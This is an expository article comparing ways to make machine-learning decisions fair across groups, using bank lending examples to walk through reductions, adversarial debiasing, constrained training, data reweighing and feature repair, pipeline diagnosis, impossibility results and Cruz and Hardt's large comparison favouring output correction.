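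In the counterexample, the first round produces the model that lends by group. Each mistake carries a penalty of 1. For each loan in group 1, the multipliers add d to the total penalty if the borrower is a reliable payer and 9d if the borrower is a defaulter. For each loan in group 0, they subtract 9d for a reliable payer and d for a defaulter. The factor of nine comes from the group sizes. Group 1 has 450 reliable payers and group 0 has 50, so one loan to a reliable payer changes group 0's rate nine times as much. For defaulters, the group sizes are reversed.

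Refusing all 130 people in group 1 with bad payment records makes 90 mistakes. Lending to them all makes 40 mistakes and adds a penalty of 450d, so refusal has the lower total once d exceeds 1/9. Above the same threshold, lending to the 130 people in group 0 with good records has a lower total than refusing them. The learner now produces the rule that follows payment records. Its gaps are zero, so the multipliers stop rising. The early models that lend by group remain in the lottery, but their share shrinks with every round.

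Each round looks like pre-processing because the software reweights the loan files and reruns a standard learning algorithm, but the new weights depend on the latest model's decisions. The learning algorithm itself needs no information about fairness or anyone's group.

The main drawback is repeated training. As published, the algorithm trains one model per round to make the learner's move and another to check whether the game has settled. For equalized odds with two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the worst-case bound is about 1.4 million rounds, and even then the guarantee allows the gaps to exceed their limits by 11 points. The algorithm usually stops sooner, because it ends as soon as the check succeeds. But a bank that wants a different tolerance has to start again, as Globus-Harris and colleagues pointed out.

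Another drawback is that the method chooses among models at random, so two identical applicants can get different answers. When there are few constraints, Agarwal and colleagues suggested trying a grid of penalty weights instead and keeping the single model with the best trade-off. With two groups, the search covers one weight for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it covers three weights for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they thought would take too much computation.

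### Adversarial debiasing

Training a large neural network many times over is often impractical. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, instead trained two networks together in a single run. The predictor estimates the outcome. The adversary sees the predictor's output and tries to work out the person's protected attribute. The predictor's objective is roughly

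prediction loss − α × adversary's loss

so it improves by predicting the outcome well and by making the adversary fail. The number α sets the balance between the two.

The adversary's inputs determine which fairness criterion the training enforces. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's output. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, because the outcome may reveal the group. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, an adversary given only the repayment outcomes can predict the group with 90 percent accuracy. Adding the output of a predictor that lends by group raises the accuracy to 100 percent, while adding the output of one that follows payment records leaves it at 90 percent. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with the positive outcome.

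At each step the adversary adjusts its weights to guess better. The predictor's weights W then move against this direction:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Here ∇L_P and ∇L_A are the gradients of the prediction loss and the adversary's loss with respect to W. The last term changes the predictor in the direction that increases the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, since following that part could help the adversary despite the last term.

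Zhang and colleagues proved that the predictor satisfies the chosen criterion if both networks converge, the adversary is as good as possible, and it gains nothing from the predictor's output. They acknowledged that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind their convergence argument. An adversary that is too weak may also leave traces of the attribute behind.

In a test on a standard US census dataset, the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The method lowered accuracy from 86.0 to 84.5 percent, and the remaining gaps between men and women were not statistically significant.

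| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The true positive rates became equal almost entirely because the men's rate fell. The model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and two more high-earning women. Levelling down can therefore happen when the constraint is built into the training, as it can with post-processing.

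To get this result, the researchers had to increase α steadily while shrinking each training step, because at first the training often settled on models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They described the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Later experience supports this. On the same census data, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared adversarial debiasing with its own method, which adds a direct measure of unfairness to the loss. The demographic parity gap was 16.3 points for the adversarial method, with a spread of 7.5 points, and 2.1 points for the direct penalty. Researchers proposing a new method have an incentive to tune it better than its rivals, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) adds a direct penalty on the gap in average prices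 in case the adversarial training fails to converge. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing medical treatments, also combines an adversary with a direct penalty.

### Penalties and constraints

The simplest way to train for fairness is to add a penalty, c × gap, to the loss, with the coefficient c chosen in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argued that this is usually the wrong choice when the requirement is not negotiable. The coefficient sets an exchange rate between fairness and accuracy but does not specify the largest acceptable gap. The engineer has to find a suitable value by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one example, where the requirement was instead that at least half of a network's weights be zero, the search took seven runs.

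Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. Their example is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. With any coefficient below 1, the penalized minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the limit. With any coefficient above 1, it is at x = 0, which pushes sin x lower than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x. The right answer lies between these two points, and no coefficient produces it. A fairness penalty on a neural network could likewise jump from doing too little to doing too much as its coefficient increases.

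Ramirez and colleagues recommended stating the limit and letting the multiplier adjust during training, as in the reductions approach but within one run:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (gap − limit))

The multiplier on the gap rises while the model violates the limit and falls when the gap is below it. According to *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025), the extra computation is negligible because the software only has to store and update the multipliers. Stating a limit also makes it harder to weaken a requirement unnoticed. If a bank raises its permitted gap from 2 points to 4, it has openly changed its policy, whereas it can call lowering a penalty coefficient routine tuning.

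This approach has its own problems. Approval rates jump when a score crosses the cutoff, so they provide no useful gradient, and engineers usually constrain a smooth substitute. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, constrained the difference in average loss between white and non-white people in a model predicting income in Oklahoma. Their most successful algorithm reduced a measure of departure from equalized odds from 0.155 to 0.108 on new data, while the error rate rose from 20.9 to 22.3 percent. Another algorithm satisfied the constraint on losses best but did not equalize the error rates, scoring 0.168 on the same measure, slightly worse than with no constraint. They also found that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge on problems of this general kind.

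### Doing without the group label

Hardt and colleagues' correction requires every new applicant's group. Constrained training requires it only for past applicants, to set the multipliers or train the adversary. After training, the engineer can discard the multipliers or the adversary and keep a model that takes only the other features as inputs. This helps a lender that has group labels for a research sample but cannot ask its customers for theirs.

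If the model has the group as an input, constrained training may well use it. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell showed this with artificial data in which r is the group, coded 0 or 1, and u is a measurement that tends to be higher in group 1. An ordinary model based its prediction on 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the formula was 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The new model subtracts the average difference between the groups, which has the same effect as giving them separate cutoffs. A model without r would have to make this adjustment indirectly, through other features, and might lose some accuracy.

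Post-processing can also use an estimate of each applicant's group instead of the group label. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, did this for equalized odds by estimating the probability of each combination of group and outcome, since the outcome is unknown at decision time. The fairness guarantee then depends on how accurate these estimates are. Still, a lender that lacks group labels for new applicants need not retrain its model for that reason alone.

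### Do the two approaches converge?

Much theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the gap between the two sides. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) showed that when a model must predict a number, such as a salary, under demographic parity, ordinary training followed by correction can achieve the best possible worst-case accuracy. Researchers could therefore focus on improving ordinary prediction and leave fairness to the correction step.

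*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a training method and a correction method from the same formula for the best fair classifier. Neither method needs the group label at decision time. The paper proves that both approach the same Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be made fairer without losing accuracy, or vice versa. The proof for correction requires good estimates of the underlying probabilities, which are unavailable in Woodworth and colleagues' examples. The two results are compatible because correction can lose anywhere from nothing to almost everything, depending on how much information the score contains.

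Zhang, Li and colleagues also combined the methods by training under a constraint until the gap fell below a threshold, then correcting the outputs. The combination usually performed between the two separate methods, which seems to count against the two-step procedure. However, Woodworth and colleagues added their second step to guarantee a small gap among new applicants, which a better average trade-off does not provide.

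Some goals may still be better served by constraining the training. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) aims to equalize how much rejected applicants in each group would have to change, for instance by paying off debt, before the bank would approve them. It argues that post-processing cannot achieve this because it leaves the model's decision boundary unchanged. The argument holds for corrections that reverse decisions at random, which give applicants nothing to work toward. A group-specific cutoff does move the boundary, but by the same number of score points for everyone in the group. It cannot change which features count toward the score, or how much an applicant gains by improving them.

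## The case for changing the data and the wider process

Equalized odds carries over any injustice in the recorded outcomes. People who favor intervening early therefore argue that a bank should correct its records, or change the process that produced them, before it adjusts a model.

### When the record is biased

Suppose the bank trains its model on loan officers' past decisions instead of on repayments. Of 100 past applicants, 60 were from group 0 and 40 from group 1, and 80 percent of each group would have repaid. The officers approved all 48 applicants in group 0 who would have repaid, but only 12 of the 32 in group 1. They refused the other 20 because those applicants lived in a certain district. They approved nobody who would have defaulted.

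A model that copies the officers exactly has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups when judged against their recorded decisions. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, and a correction based on that criterion would change nothing. But among applicants who would really have repaid, the model approves 100 percent in group 0 and only 37.5 percent in group 1. A check for demographic parity would have revealed the problem, because the model approves 80 percent of all applicants in group 0 and 30 percent in group 1.

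*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. A hospital wants to offer a treatment to the patients who need it most, but it has no record of need, so it trains a model on past healthcare costs. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members have had lower costs than equally sick people in the majority. The model can then satisfy equalized odds on costs even though the selected minority patients are sicker than the selected majority patients.

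Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, started from cases such as an employment bureau whose records favored white men for senior jobs, and a survey in which some interviewers were quicker than others to record a patient as anxious. They proposed removing the link between group and outcome from the training data, then training an ordinary model on the modified data. The model would not need to know anyone's group when making decisions.

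### Reweighing

Their best-known method, reweighing, leaves every file as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. The weight of a file with group a and recorded outcome y is

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were independent. The denominator is the share who actually have it. In the bank's data, 40 percent of applicants belong to group 1 and the officers approved 60 percent of all applicants, so under independence 24 percent of applicants would be in the "group 1, approved" cell. Only 12 percent are, so each of them gets a weight of 2.

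| Group | Officers' decision | People | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approved | 48 | 36 | 0.75 |
| 0 | Refused | 12 | 24 | 2.00 |
| 1 | Approved | 12 | 24 | 2.00 |
| 1 | Refused | 28 | 16 | 0.57 |

Applying the weights gives the expected counts, so the weighted approval rate is 60 percent in both groups. The overall rate is still 60 percent.

Whether reweighing undoes the officers' bias depends on how they chose whom to refuse. Suppose they refused the 20 reliable payers arbitrarily, so that all 32 reliable payers in group 1 have similar files. An ordinary model that uses group membership would estimate an approval rate of 37.5 percent for them, since 12 of the 32 were approved, and refuse them all. After reweighing, the approvals weigh 24 and the refusals 11.4, so the rate rises to 68 percent and the model correctly approves all 32. But if the officers refused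 everyone in group 1 from a particular district, the data contain no approvals for that group and district to reweigh. A model flexible enough to learn the officers' rule will still learn it.

A related method, massaging, changes the recorded outcomes. The number of label pairs to switch is the gap in approval rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total, which here is 0.5 × 60 × 40 / 100 = 12. Engineers train a preliminary model to rank the applicants, then mark the 12 highest-ranked refusals in group 1 as approved and the 12 lowest-ranked approvals in group 0 as refused. This equalizes the approval rates with the fewest label changes possible without altering the overall rate, but in the example it also turns 12 correct decisions about group 0 into wrong ones. For software that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicated some files and dropped others until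 each cell reached its expected size.

All these methods treat the whole gap between groups as bias. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders later objected in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of it. If the bank trained on actual repayments and the groups repaid at different rates, reweighing would hide a true difference. The bank therefore needs some reason from outside the data to think the record is wrong.

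### Changing the features

Other pre-processing methods change the features but not the outcomes, so that a model cannot infer anyone's group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) explains why this limits unequal treatment. It uses the 80 percent rule, a US hiring guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of another group's as a warning sign.

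Suppose a rule reaches that limit by selecting 30 percent of a minority and at least 37.5 percent of the majority. Someone could guess that everyone selected is from the majority and everyone else is from the minority. The guess would be wrong for 30 percent of the minority and at most 62.5 percent of the majority, an average error of at most 46.25 percent. So if no method can guess the group from the features with an average error that low, no rule based on those features can select 30 percent of the minority and reach the limit. In general, the error threshold is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority selected.

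Their method, the disparate impact remover, replaces each value x of a feature with

x′ = F_M⁻¹(F_a(x))

F_a(x) is the person's rank within group a, as a fraction from 0 to 1. F_M⁻¹ converts that rank into a value from a common distribution M. At each rank, M's value is the median of the groups' values at that rank, which for two groups is their midpoint.

Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Nobody can then infer a person's sex from the new score, and the order within each sex stays the same. Texas did something similar when it admitted the top tenth of every high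 school's class to its state university.

A bank that wants to keep more of the original information can move each value only part of the way:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λF_M⁻¹(F_a(x))

With λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5.

The method repairs one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. For example, two features might rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. The method also leaves recorded outcomes unchanged, even if they are biased. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, found the same gap in recorded outcomes before and after the repair on three datasets, and concluded that the method has limited effect. This was a poor test, because the repair could not have changed that gap. A fair test would examine the decisions of a model trained on the repaired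 features.

The correlation remover, described in Fairlearn's *Preprocessing*, is a simpler transformation. For one feature and two groups coded 0 and 1, it amounts to

x′ = x − αb(A − Ā)

where b is the difference between the groups' averages, Ā is the average of A, and α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no remaining correlation). If Feldman and colleagues' test had equal numbers of men and women, full removal would subtract 75 points from every woman's score and add 75 to every man's. Both averages would be 475, but the women's scores would still be spread twice as widely, and nearly everyone above 650 would be a woman. A linear model could not use this difference in spread, but a more flexible one could.

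Both methods treat people differently depending on their group, and the bank must transform new applicants' files in the same way. The bank therefore needs to know each new applicant's group, which reweighing does not require.

### Learned fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, went further and replaced the whole file. Their method describes each applicant by her resemblance to a small number of prototypes, which are typical profiles that the software learns from the data. Park, in *Fairness in Learning 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives the probability of assigning applicant x to prototype k as

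P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Here v_k is the prototype's profile and d is a distance that gives each feature its own learned weight. If there are only two prototypes, someone at a distance of 1 from the first and 2 from the second is assigned to the first with a probability of 73 percent and to the second with a probability of 27 percent.

Slides from a University of Toronto course list three aims for the new description. It should lose information about the group, keep as much other information about the applicant as possible, and remain useful for the decision. The first aim requires

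P(Z = k | A = 1) = P(Z = k | A = 0) for every k

If this holds, any rule based only on the prototype gives both groups the same approval rate, which is demographic parity. A trusted body could then prepare the descriptions for a lender it does not trust, because the lender could not use them to favor a group.

The aims conflict, and the software can satisfy the first by sacrificing almost everything else. In Oldfield and colleagues' tests, it cut positive labels from 2,795 to 161 in a dataset of 5,278 criminal defendants. In a German credit dataset, it labelled all 1,000 people "good risk", which removes any gap between groups but gives a bank no basis for deciding whom to lend to.

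### Testing corrections against a known truth

With real data, researchers can't easily tell whether a correction has found the unbiased answer, because nobody knows that answer. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data, adding known biases to it, and checking whether a corrected model matched the best possible rule for the original data.

Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved that training under equalized odds can recover the best rule even when the training data are missing some of the minority's successful members, chosen at random. The theorem assumes that there is enough data and that the best rule would approve the same share of both groups. The deletions leave fewer successful minority members, but the best rule approves the same fraction of them as before, so it still satisfies equalized odds on the damaged data, whereas a rule that wrongly refuses the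 minority does not.

In the experiments, the minority made up 20 percent of the population. Each person had three features, and each group had its own best rule. The researchers flipped 40 percent of the outcomes at random as noise and deleted some of the minority's positive examples. They trained a simple seven-parameter model with and without an equalized-odds constraint, which they enforced with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. They measured how often the model agreed with the best rule on undamaged data, averaged over 50 runs.

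The theorem's prediction held only with a lot of data. Across all levels of deletion, the constrained model matched the best rule 83.7 percent of the time when trained on 300 examples, 94.2 percent with 3,000 and 98.2 percent with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model did better when no more than a fifth of the minority's positives were missing.

Mild damage to the data may need no correction. Of every 100 minority members whom the best rule approves, 60 have positive outcomes and 40 have negative ones. On the damaged data, approving these people remains more accurate than rejecting them until more than a third of the positives are missing, leaving fewer than 40.

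The researchers then tried other kinds of damage, with 30,000 training examples.

| Damage to the data | Agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| Minority's positives missing, equal base rates | 98% overall |
| Minority's positives missing, base rates of 50% (minority) and 80% (majority) | 42% in the minority |
| Minority members missing regardless of outcome | Above 90% in the minority for smaller losses, 69% when 99% are missing |
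| Outcomes wrong more or less often in the minority | Falls in the minority as the error rates diverge |
| One feature missing for some of the minority | Above 95% for most amounts, 64% when missing for all |

Equalized odds worked fairly well when people or features were missing from the data. It failed when base rates differed between groups or when labels were wrong at different rates, because the best rule then violates the constraint, so enforcing the constraint moves the model away from that rule. For example, with base rates of 80 and 50 percent and 40 percent noise, the best rule's true positive rates are 86 and 60 percent. If both groups have a base rate of 50 percent but 40 percent of labels are wrong in the majority and 20 percent in the minority, the best rule's true positive rates appear to be 60 and 80 percent.

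Correcting the outputs with Hardt and colleagues' method gave very similar results in the original setting. Constrained training did better when a feature was missing, because it could allow a small gap to improve accuracy.

In another test, Akpinar and colleagues applied the correlation remover to data that under-represented one group. The correction seemed to help more as the under-representation worsened when they evaluated it on the biased data, but it made little difference on data without that bias. An auditor with only the biased records would see the misleading result.

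The experiments used small models and artificial data with very noisy outcomes, so the percentages will not carry over to a real lender. The reasons for the failures do not depend on those details. The experiments show where equalized odds fails, but they did not test reweighing, so they are not evidence that reweighing would succeed in the same cases.

### Tracing a disparity to its source

Reweighing adjusts the data before training, but it doesn't involve finding out how they came to be that way. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) grouped manipulating the training data with constraints and output corrections, because engineers use all of them to enforce a chosen metric. They argued that engineers should instead look through the whole model-building process for the decision that caused the disparity, change that decision and test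 again.

The choice of prediction target may cause the unfairness. One program that offered extra care to the sickest patients used a model that predicted healthcare costs. Researchers compared costs with measures of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, and found that the relationship differed between black and white patients. The form of the target can matter too. A model for choosing tax audits can predict how many dollars someone has misreported or whether the amount exceeds a threshold, and the two versions select very different people.

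In other cases, the sample or the features cause the unfairness. Some kinds of regulated facility are concentrated in areas with large minority populations, so the types of permit report included in the data can create or reduce a disparity in environmental enforcement. Dropping every record with a missing value, instead of estimating the value, can also change a model's fairness considerably.

Finding the cause of a disparity can be slow. In 2020 the lender Upstart and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, agreed to an investigation of racial disparities in Upstart's lending model. The law firm Relman Colfax ran the investigation and found a gap in approval rates between black and white applicants. It then trained models on many combinations of features and found a model that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model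 before it was finished. Black and colleagues thought better diagnostic tools might have found an alternative faster, but few such tools exist. Of about 1,000 fairness papers they collected, roughly 300 dealt with a specific stage of building a model, and most of that work concerned the statistical modeling itself.

They also tested whether people could diagnose problems without such tools. They gave 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, then 30 minutes to explain a harm in a field the students had chosen. Many could not connect the harm to a plausible cause. A group studying child welfare suggested that risk scores disadvantaged black families because the software recorded only three racial categories, but that would not explain the disadvantage. Professionals with more time and access to the data might do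 better, but the exercise suggests that telling engineers to look for the root cause is not enough.

### From the model to the organization

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness, thinks even this search is too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, its staff and the people affected. He argues that a model's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to those people, so the model itself is the wrong kind of thing to call fair or unfair.

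His evidence includes a risk score that judges in Kentucky used when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within a single county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the score alone would not have predicted the overall racial gap.

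Narayanan also argues that comparing groups leaves out other injustices. Equal error rates would not settle whether a court may detain someone for a crime he has not committed. Vendors of automated hiring tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind him. A tool like this could satisfy every criterion in the fairness literature and still be useless. Narayanan would rather study how institutions set their goals, how much discretion their staff should have, and how people can appeal decisions.

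The Kentucky case is strong evidence about advice that people can ignore. It applies less well to a bank that automatically lends to everyone above a cutoff, because the bank's error rates are then the same as the model's. Even then, error rates do not show whether the loans are on good terms or whether a refused applicant can get a mistake in her file corrected.

The bank also has to make decisions while any reform is under way, and whatever model it uses will have some gap between groups. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook that Narayanan wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, says organizations should not wait for social reforms, which take years or decades. The bank can apply a constraint or a group-specific cutoff without knowing why the disparity arose. The chapter still calls such measures crude, because they usually favor a group without considering who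 within it is most deserving. A model trained with such a constraint may also leave some subgroup worse off than before.

Narayanan himself names a few cases in which treating discrimination as a problem with the algorithm led to action. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and British police altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure.

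### Do root-cause fixes work?

Some changes to the process have had large measured effects. *A broader view of discrimination* reports that when mortgage lenders replaced underwriters' discretion with automated rules, approvals of minority and low-income applicants rose by nearly 30 percent and predictions of default improved. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that lenders can approve more of these applicants without predicting default less accurately. The chapter also describes an observational study of hiring in mostly white firms. A black hire was nearly 75 percent less likely when these firms recruited through employees' referrals than when they advertised in newspapers, which suggests that changing how firms recruit could make a large difference.

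Other remedies have a weaker record. A 2009 review covered nearly a thousand attempts to reduce prejudice, which is the aim of diversity training. It found few field experiments, and those gave little evidence that the training works. Restricting people's discretion can also fail if they keep some of it. In Kentucky, even the same judge was more likely to override the score's recommendation for black defendants than for white ones.

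There is even less evidence for fixes to the model-building process. Black and colleagues describe one success in machine translation. Some languages fared worse because the software divided their words too coarsely, and dividing them more finely reduced the disparity. They also discuss datasheets, which are forms where a dataset's creators must record how they collected it and what might be wrong with it. They found no study of whether datasheets prevent problems when engineers build a real model.

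## Does the stage change what fairness costs?

Supporters of each stage can point to cases where it outperforms the others. Researchers have trained thousands of models to compare how much accuracy each method loses. The largest comparison on tabular data, such as bank records, favors correcting the model's outputs. But some conflicts follow from simple arithmetic, and no choice of stage avoids them.

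### A conflict no stage can remove

A bank may want its approvals to be equally reliable in every group. It can measure reliability by precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. Researchers call equal precision across groups predictive parity.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. For any group with base rate p,

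FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. Out of N applicants, the bank approves TPR × p × N who would repay. For each of them, it also approves (1 − precision) / precision people who would default. Dividing the number of approved applicants who would default by the total number who would default, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose the bank achieves a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent:

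| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 300 | 120 |
| Would default, and approved | 75 | 30 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A defaulter in group 0 is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group 1. If the bank raised group 1's false positive rate to 15 percent, it would approve 120 defaulters alongside 120 reliable payers, and precision in that group would fall to 50 percent. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, or if the bank approves no defaulters or no reliable payers.

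Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Unless all groups repay at the same rate or prediction is perfect, a score that matches the true chance of repayment in every group cannot also have the same average across groups both for borrowers who repay and for those who default.

These results hold for any set of decisions or scores, however the bank produced them. The bank therefore has to choose a criterion before it can ask which stage meets it with the least loss of performance.

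### Putting the methods on equal terms

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) examined whether newer methods had improved on the output correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Hundreds of papers had reported improvements, but Cruz and Hardt argued that two flaws made many of their comparisons unreliable.

One flaw in the comparison was that the methods allowed different gaps between groups. Engineers usually applied the output correction with exact equality, while the rival methods left a small gap, which preserved some accuracy. Popular software had no version of the correction that allowed a gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote one, which is a linear program like the original.

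The other flaw was that the methods started from different models. If a new method using a strong learning algorithm beats a correction applied to a weak one, the gain may come from the algorithm. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *FFB* that papers reported accuracies from about 68 to 85 percent on Adult, the census income dataset that most fairness researchers use. A difference that large can easily hide how much a fairness method reduces accuracy.

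Cruz and Hardt's solution was "unprocessing", which roughly reverses an output correction. In an invented example, a fairness-trained model is 78 percent accurate with a gap of 2 points, and an ordinary model is 80 percent accurate with a gap of 15 points, so neither is better on both measures. The researchers keep the fairness-trained model's scores, drop the fairness requirement, and pick the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy in each group. If this raises the model's accuracy to 79 percent, its scores are slightly worse than the ordinary model's. Correcting the ordinary model until its gap is also 2 points should then give at least 78 percent accuracy, provided its scores remain the better of the two at every gap.

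Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that match the true chance of repayment in each group. Cruz and Hardt proved that with such scores, the cutoff that minimizes losses is the same for every group:

cutoff = cost of a bad loan / (cost of a bad loan + cost of refusing a good borrower)

If a single cutoff leaves unequal error rates, moving the cutoffs apart to equalize them costs the lender money.

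### Eleven thousand models

The main tests used five prediction tasks from a 2018 US census survey: income, employment, public health coverage, commuting time and whether someone had recently moved. Each dataset covered between 0.6 million and 2.3 million people. A sixth dataset, from a survey of medical care, had about 49,000 records. Race was the protected attribute throughout.

The researchers used four ordinary learning algorithms: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They paired these with two pre-processing methods, Zemel and colleagues' learned representations and Fairlearn's correlation remover. They also tested three in-processing methods: both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach, and a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 randomly chosen settings,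 for 1,000 models per test. They ran 11 tests, using each census task twice, once with four racial groups and once with only black and white people, and the medical survey once.

For each census test, they:

1. trained the 1,000 models on 60 percent of the data;
2. unprocessed every model on a further 20 percent and chose the most accurate, ignoring fairness;
3. corrected that one model's outputs for a range of permitted gaps, one point apart;
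4. compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20 percent.

In all 11 tests, the corrected model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. One version of the reductions approach and the constrained form of boosting did next best. The pre-processing methods did worst. Learned representations could make the gap very small, but only with a steep loss of accuracy.

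Correcting the outputs also required much less computation. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while the reductions approach took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary boosting. Models trained under a constraint varied widely in how closely they met it, whereas an engineer correcting outputs can set the gap directly.

On three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. The method was the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and a version of the reductions approach for moving house. The winning procedure on these tasks therefore combined two stages.

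Cruz and Hardt reasoned that these methods must have found better scores, since the models were still the most accurate after unprocessing. They suggested that extra computing time might be one reason, because the reductions approach trains many models. They also cited research suggesting that fairness constraints can make a model more robust to mislabeled data or help it generalize better.

Chance may explain much of why fairness-trained models won three of the five tests. All the winners used gradient boosting, and only 50 of the 300 boosted models in each test were ordinary ones. If all six kinds of boosted model produced equally good scores, a fairness-trained model would win five times out of six. The three wins are therefore weak evidence that fairness training improves scores. The study supports finding the most accurate score by any available method and then setting the cutoffs.

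Hardt co-developed the method that performed best, which is a reason to want confirmation from other researchers. He and Cruz released their code and the results for every model.

### Where the result may not hold

Hardt and colleagues' theorem supports output correction only when the score is close to ideal. Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples in their own data, but they noted that scores may be further from ideal on small datasets. The margins of error for the medical survey were also wide enough to hide a real difference.

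Some of the tests also had little unfairness to correct. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points with four racial groups and 16 points with only black and white people. On two of the other tasks with two groups, the gap was below 1 point before any correction, so those tests are weak evidence about which method is best.

All 11 tests used equalized odds, and the corrected model needed each person's race to make a decision. A lender without that information cannot use the winning method, and the study did not examine which method would work best for such a lender. It also did not test the models on a substantially different population.

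The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on a dataset of 856 school students that has two sets of labels: people's guesses about how well each student would do, and the actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses, which they assumed were more biased, and measured accuracy against each set.

Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. Methods with the best trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results, so testing on biased records can lead to choosing the wrong method. This is only one small dataset, and the actual results may contain some bias too. Defrance and colleagues did not think the census data had biased labels, so the finding does not directly undermine Cruz and Hardt's results. The finding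 matters more for a bank that trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions.

*ABCFair* also tested Cruz and Hardt's correction software, and the software's results depended on what the model had to produce. One test predicted public health coverage and compared groups by sex, age and race. An ordinary neural network was 78.8 percent accurate, but at least one group's rate of positive decisions differed from the overall rate by 50 percent. The correction brought every group within 10 percent of the overall rate and kept accuracy at 77.5 percent. Of the nine other methods, only the reductions approach also met that limit, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

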